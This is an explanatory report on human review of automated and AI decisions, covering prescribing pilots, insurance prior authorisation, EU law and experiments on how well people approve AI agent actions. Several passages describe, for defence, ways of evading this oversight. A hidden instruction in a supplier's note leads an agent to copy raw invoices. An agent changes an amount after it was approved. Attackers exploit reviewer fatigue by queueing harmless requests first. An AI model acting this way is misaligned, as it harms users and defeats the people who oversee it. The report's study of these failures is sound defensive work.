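Utah requires companies in pilots such as Nolla's to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate return to full human review. This rule is sound for visible failures but could miss a gradual decline in quality, so the company should also agree on triggers for that before the pilot starts.

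One missed hard stop should be enough to require a return to full review, because the rule exists to prevent that error. A change to the model, its instructions or the drug list should also require it. Full review after every minor correction would be expensive, so a company could first replay old cases through the new version. If no decisions change, a short period of full review may be enough. A change that makes the AI approve more requests should restart the count for the patients it affects.

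A set number of disagreements between physicians and the AI should trigger a review of everything. If physicians normally disagree with the AI in 4 percent of cases and check 100 prescriptions a month, nine or more disagreements would occur by chance in only about 2 percent of months, so nine is a reasonable threshold. A sudden shift in patients' ages or medicines, or in the share of cases the AI escalates, is also a reason to review everything until someone can explain the shift. Pharmacists can also flag problems, since prescriptions from Doctronic's AI carry a label and pharmacists can refer any of them to a physician.

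A sample set as a percentage of prescriptions can be too small to reveal a problem when volume is low. If an update raises the error rate to 2 percent and the company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one error. With 100 prescriptions a month, the sample contains only ten cases and the chance falls to 18 percent. The state could also require a minimum of 150 reviews a month, or a review of every case if there are fewer. At any larger volume, 150 reviews would catch at least one error about 95 percent of the time at the same error rate, provided that reviewers recognise the errors.

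Returning to full review requires physicians with time to do it. A company that has been reviewing a 10 percent sample would suddenly need ten times as many reviews. If it cannot provide them, new requests should wait or go to an ordinary telehealth visit rather than be handled by the AI unsupervised, however long the queue is.

### Coverage rules put a person on the refusing side

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before giving certain treatments. Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers older people, has used it sparingly. In January 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial of it, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers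 a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

Technology companies use AI and other software to compare each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision that a request does not meet those rules, but sets no equivalent requirement for approvals. A doctor whose request fails can submit it again with more evidence.

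The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews avert, so they have a financial reason to refuse. The clinician is a check on that incentive, but a weak one if employed by the same company. Savings alone can't show whether WISeR works, because wrongful refusals save money too. CMS would need outside clinicians to judge a random sample of refusals without knowing the original decision. It would also need to count how many patients never received care they were entitled to.

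California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make these decisions and consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The tools also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Texas and Arizona passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

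A rule that only a doctor may refuse coverage does not guarantee that the doctor reads the case. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. Regulators can check whether doctors are reviewing cases by asking insurers for the time spent on each refusal and the share of software recommendations that doctors overturn.

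### Human review under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit or of a public benefit would normally qualify. An exam result can also qualify if, for instance, it decides whether a student gets a university place.

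The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

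The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential assistance, schools use it to assess learning or admit students, or lenders use it to judge creditworthiness. In the EU, an essay-marking engine like the one in Texas would probably count as high-risk. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The act does not generally require a person to decide every case, so staged review like Utah's could be compatible with it.

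These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Automatic approval with human refusal

Article 22 can in principle also cover a favourable decision, but someone who got what they asked for has little reason to invoke it. The laws on coverage likewise protect a known person who has lost something and can complain. A wrongful grant usually harms taxpayers, other policyholders or a company's owners, who may never learn of it. Fraud and security controls protect them instead. The AI Act reflects this division by excluding systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit.

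Prescriptions are an exception because a wrongful approval can harm the recipient. Utah's agreements leave patients free to sue, and the state requires companies to carry insurance or cover claims themselves. Utah's physicians also start by reviewing the AI's approvals for that reason. As they review fewer approvals, though, the Utah pilots will increasingly resemble the coverage rules. The AI will issue most prescriptions, and physicians will mainly see the cases it declines to approve. One kind of refusal in Doctronic's agreement already bypasses physicians. If the AI cannot match a patient to the name on a prescription, it responds that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support.

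There is a good argument for letting the AI approve requests automatically and having people review the ones it would refuse. Most requests are usually valid, so most applicants get an immediate answer and reviewers can spend their time on doubtful cases. In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 requests are justified. The AI approves 95 percent of the justified requests and 10 percent of the others, or 8,650 in total. People review the remaining 1,350, less than a seventh of all requests, and if they judge correctly, they prevent 450 wrongful refusals.

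The other 100 wrongful grants, however, go through without review. Suppose people then learn of a phrase that gets half of all unjustified requests approved, and another 1,000 people use it to make such requests. Wrongful grants rise from 100 to 600, but the reviewers' record still looks perfect, because they see only the 500 new attempts that failed and correctly refuse them all.

Medicare's spending on skin substitutes shows how expensive weak review of approvals can be, even without AI. CMS says this spending rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and blames abusive pricing and the use of products with little evidence of benefit. WISeR is partly an attempt to strengthen that review.

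The design can still work if other checks guard against wrongful approvals. Hard limits help, because a list of eight acne creams is a much smaller target for abuse than an open list of drugs. A random audit of approvals would have exposed the hypothetical abuse, since a sample of 100 would contain about seven wrongful grants instead of one. Reviewers who notice the same phrase in dozens of refused requests can search the approved ones for it.

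How a company is paid should influence which of its decisions a person reviews. If it earns a share of avoided spending, its refusals need the closest outside review. If it sells subscriptions to people who want a prescription, its approvals do. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases, but that will be hard to ensure once physicians' time is the main cost the AI saves.

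## What human approvers catch and what their review costs

Human review prevents wrongful grants only if the reviewer notices them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. Most experiments on such approvers involve agents that write code or run errands, not agents that grant benefits. Across the experiments, people stopped between about 5% and 75% of bad actions, depending on how rare the bad actions were, how many requests came before them and what the screen showed.

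### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated classifier, instead of the user, the default approver of actions in its coding agent, Claude Code. To support the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, where the agent regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine one, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

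The dangerous command was blocked by 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

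Human review also added little to the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of single permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Most commands are safe and a plan offers more to disagree with, so the gap does not prove that people approve prompts carelessly. But people may also review plans more carefully, because each one describes a whole piece of work and they see far fewer of them. Similarly, a manager may examine a proposed rule, such as crediting half the price of any late meal, more closely than the four-hundredth credit issued under it.

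The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also reviewed commands rather than grants. A $200 credit on a $40 order is easier to recognise as wrong than a line of code, but an undeserved $20 credit may be harder.

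A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report for this experiment. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both rates for real use. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 harmful ones. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people check major changes to live systems themselves.

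The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for an action. The check protects the user in coding, but a user asking for a refund may be cheating. The one change the design needs for grants is to treat the user's message as a claim and test it against the company's policy and records.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

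Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An employee who reviews refunds usually can't switch off the checkpoint, but approving everything has the same effect.

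People do much better when bad actions are common and the prompts are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of those seven and took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 decisions. Some of the overreaching actions they allowed may reflect preference more than inattention, since 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

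Another group in the same study set rules in advance for when the assistant had to ask. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group approved 67 percent of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. The comparison is loose because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, but it suggests that fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful.

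Wrongful grants are usually rare, which makes reviewers more likely to miss them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of those images. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

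The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If three reviewers each independently catch 13.6 percent of wrongful grants, a majority vote catches only about 5 percent. Letting any one reviewer block a grant catches more than a third, but also causes more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Some images had known answers, and the platform told users immediately whether they had labelled these correctly. The researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20 to 50 percent and kept it at 20 percent in the rest of the queue. Users then missed fewer cancerous cells throughout the queue but raised more false alarms. A company could mix made-up examples of wrongful grants into its review queue and tell reviewers immediately whether they had caught them. This would also measure what share of wrongful grants reviewers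 catch, which a company cannot learn from real cases alone.

Expert reviewers also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If the doctors who check AI prescriptions did no better, the error-free run of 500 cases discussed earlier could rule out only error rates above about 2 percent.

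Reviewers may also put effort into the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. They spotted the visible failures easily but often missed the silent ones, frequently with high confidence. Many had run generic checks that could not have revealed the fault. Similarly, an approver cannot learn when a dinner arrived by carefully rereading the complaint that it was late.

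*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on reviewers doing their ordinary work, covering 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. They approved 27.9 percent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the AI code may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. They recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals.

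### A model of limited attention

If attention runs out, reviewing more cases can mean catching fewer errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A program scores each action's risk, mostly with a language model, and sends every action above a chosen threshold to one reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is the probability of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the workload so far:

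reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, reaching 90 percent at the 30th review and 20 percent at the 65th, and stays at 20 percent after that.

A high threshold for review lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, while a low one tires the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends 64 percent of actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones get through. When the reviewer sees every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through.

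These results come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, but they started at about 17 percent, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100 percent and never rests. In the same model, five reviewers with 25 actions each would catch everything, so the simulation is a reason to avoid overloading one person but doesn't count against reviewing every case. About two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, a far higher share than in most streams of grants.

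An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by submitting many harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, when the system escalated 88 percent of routine actions to reviewers, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40 percent chance of approval. When the system escalated 26 percent, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to work. Fraudsters could try this on a refund team by submitting many small, valid claims before a fraudulent one. A company can weaken the attack by sending the largest claims to reviewers at the start of their shifts, whatever order the claims arrived in.

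### The cost of finding 200 wrongful grants

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 grants a month and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewing every grant for two minutes would take about 3,300 hours a month, the work of about 21 full-time employees. If the reviewers caught 13.6 percent of the wrong grants, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers in an experiment, they would find about 27. All the figures in this example are invented except that catch rate.

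Suppose a filter flags 2,000 grants, including 160 of the 200 wrong ones. It could use any of the signals described earlier, such as an outlier score, a conflict with the records, or the kind of low confidence that sends Texas essays to human readers. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged grant, or about 333 hours in total, and catch 90 percent of the wrong ones they see, which is 144. They miss 16 and never see the other 40.

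A 90 percent catch rate is optimistic, because only 8 percent of the flagged grants are wrong, and the students who looked for cancerous cells missed half of them when they were about that rare. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with reviewers paid $40 an hour.

| Design | Hours | Wrong grants found | Cost per wrong grant found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all, 13.6% caught | 3,333 | 27 | $4,900 |
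| Review all, 59.6% caught | 3,333 | 119 | $1,120 |
| Filter, 90% caught | 333 | 144 | $93 |
| Filter, 50% caught | 333 | 80 | $167 |
| Filter, 13.6% caught | 333 | 22 | $613 |
| Weaker filter that flags 80 wrong grants, 90% caught | 333 | 72 | $185 |

In every row, the filter still costs less than full review per wrongful grant found. Even if reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they find 22 wrongful grants instead of 27 for a tenth of the money. But if people catch 59.6 percent, full review finds more wrongful grants than three of the filter's four versions, so a company with very large sums at stake may still choose full review.

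A simulation based on real payment errors also favours telling reviewers where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated extra reviews before payment in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. One method directed reviews using a statistical model that ranked cases by risk. The other added AI flags that pointed to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that differ from a pay stub. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6 percent of spending. Where both methods could bring errors below that level, the ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the ranking with flags.

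Chohlas-Wood used real payment errors but assumed that 80 percent of the AI's flags were right, and that a reviewer could check a flag in five minutes and correct 80 percent of the real errors. Without a flag, a reviewer was assumed to take ten minutes to check one part of a case, with a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors there. Much of the sevenfold advantage follows from these assumptions, although the combined method stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them. The simulated AI could not find income that an applicant had never reported, because the file contained no trace of it.

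The amount of review needed also depends on how easy it is to identify the agent's errors, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 29.6 percent of its work and the other 39.2 percent. At 100,000 grants a month, that difference would mean 9,600 more reviews each month.

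### When a review pays for itself

Review also delays honest users. In the example, checking every grant delays 99,800 correct ones, while using the filter delays 1,840. If each delay costs $1 in support calls and lost business, the delays add $99,800 a month to the cost of full review and $1,840 to the cost of filtered review.

Reviewers also refuse some valid grants. In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action blocked about 6 percent of the actions the task required. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 110 of the 1,840 honest users the filter flagged, which is not far below the number of wrongful grants they stop (144). The number might be lower if reviewers know that most flagged grants are valid, but a company would have to measure it to find out.

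A review is worth doing when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its full cost:

p × c × L > R + (1 − p) × d

In this rule, p is the probability that the grant is wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong grant, and L is the loss that a catch prevents. R is the cost of the reviewer's time, and d is the average cost to an honest user, including delay and the risk of a wrongful refusal.

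For the filtered grants, p is 8 percent, c is 90 percent and ten minutes of review cost $6.67. With d at $1, the left side is 0.072 × L and the right side is $7.59, so review saves money if a wrongful grant costs more than about $105. When reviewers spend two minutes on every grant, with a 13.6 percent catch rate, the loss has to exceed about $8,600. Neither design would save money if the agent granted only $20 credits.

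The rule can also show how likely an error must be before a grant is worth reviewing. For the same ten-minute review, the probability of error must exceed 40 percent for a $20 loss, about 4 percent for $200 and 0.17 percent for $5,000. The average grant in the example has a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong, so if larger grants are no safer than the rest, people should review every grant that could lose $5,000. A filter that applies the same suspicion threshold to all amounts will therefore waste reviewers' time on small grants and skip large ones that need review.

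Applying the rule to a whole queue can justify reviews that cost more than they save. Suppose each wrong grant loses $200, and the 500 most suspicious of the 2,000 flagged grants include 120 of the 160 wrong ones. Reviewing all 2,000 saves more than it costs overall, but reviewing the other 1,500 costs about $11,500, including delay, and prevents only $7,200 in losses. The company should review only the first 500 or find a faster way to check the rest.

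L often differs from the face value of the grant. It is lower if the company could recover part of the money later, and much higher if one discovery closes a loophole that many people are using, so a random audit can be worth its cost even when most individual reviews are not. For account access or a prescription, someone must first put a value on the harm. Where nobody can do that credibly, a fixed review requirement is more sensible than a formula.

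The company also has to estimate p, which it can do with a random audit, and c, which it can do with planted cases. If it assumes that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors when they really catch 30 percent, its estimate of the break-even loss will be a third of the true figure.

### Showing what an action adds up to

Improving the review screen can help people catch more errors, but making it clearer does not always have that effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of Magentic-UI, the system for supervising web agents described earlier, to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the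 agent was right.

An action can look harmless to an approver when the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

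Grants can add up in the same way when one customer collects a refund, a credit and a free replacement for the same order.

The researchers' solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction on the approval screen. It also shows the exact action that will run, taken from software records and not from the agent's description. A short passage then states the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones, with links to the supporting records. The reviewer, not the software, judges whether the action is forbidden.

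Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Valid requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
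| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log but organises them better, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organisation. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen.

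The catch rates would probably be lower in a real queue, where far fewer than half the requests are bad. Still, the extra review time is cheap for all but the smallest grants. The ledger takes 17 seconds longer to review than the short description, which costs about 19 cents at $40 an hour. If 8 percent of grants are wrong and the ledger raises the catch rate from 45 to 76 percent, as it did in the experiment, the extra time pays for itself when a wrong grant would lose more than about $8. This estimate leaves out the cost of the additional valid requests that people refuse.

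The researchers separately tested the software that tracks the earlier steps, using it to block actions without asking a person. They ran two small AI models through scripted office tasks, with an attack in 120 runs per model. With the software on, the number of runs that ended in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when parts of the log were missing, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77 percent, because the software blocked whatever it could not verify. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

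### Binding an approval to the action and the evidence

Even careful approval doesn't help if the agent can change the action afterward. For example, a reviewer may approve a $20 credit, and the agent may then change the amount to $200. A log entry showing that the reviewer clicked "approve" doesn't show which amount the reviewer saw.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that ties each approval to one exact action. When the reviewer decides, software saves the proposed action, the evidence on the screen and the policy version in a record that nobody can edit. It also calculates a hash of the action, a short code that changes if any digit of the amount changes. Only a separate program called the adapter, not the agent, has a password or key for making the payment.

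Before it pays, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The process went through the approval step that this kind of action requires.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version that the software had fixed at the start.
- The hash of the action about to run matches the one in the approval record.
- If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the policy allowed it to do so in this case.

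If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment, and the software can ask a person to decide again. In the example, the hash for $200 would not match the hash for $20. This protection fails if the agent can reach the payment system another way, so the company has to remove every other key.

The design guarantees that someone approved the specific action, but it doesn't guarantee that the approval was correct. For example, the CEO agent in Anthropic's shop approved too much, yet its records under this design would have been flawless.

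Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on approval records they rebuilt from 271,035 past decisions about AI-written code, machine translations and writing suggestions. They have not tested it in a working business. In all 252,386 cases with a saved copy of the work, the recalculated hash matched the original. They also ran the check for required approval steps on 999 invented workflows, some with a missing or misplaced step, and it made no mistakes. These tests show that the record-keeping works, but they do not measure how well the design resists a real attacker or how good reviewers' decisions are.

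The researchers also used the past decisions to test ways of saving reviewers' time. Reusing an earlier decision when a case was identical would have avoided only 0.9 percent of code reviews. For translations, skipping review of short, low-risk passages that had passed automatic checks would have avoided another 8 percent of reviews, but people had edited about 63 percent of those passages. Some of those edits may have been matters of taste. A company that wants to exempt credits under $10 from review can run the same test by counting how many of those credits its reviewers changed in past cases.
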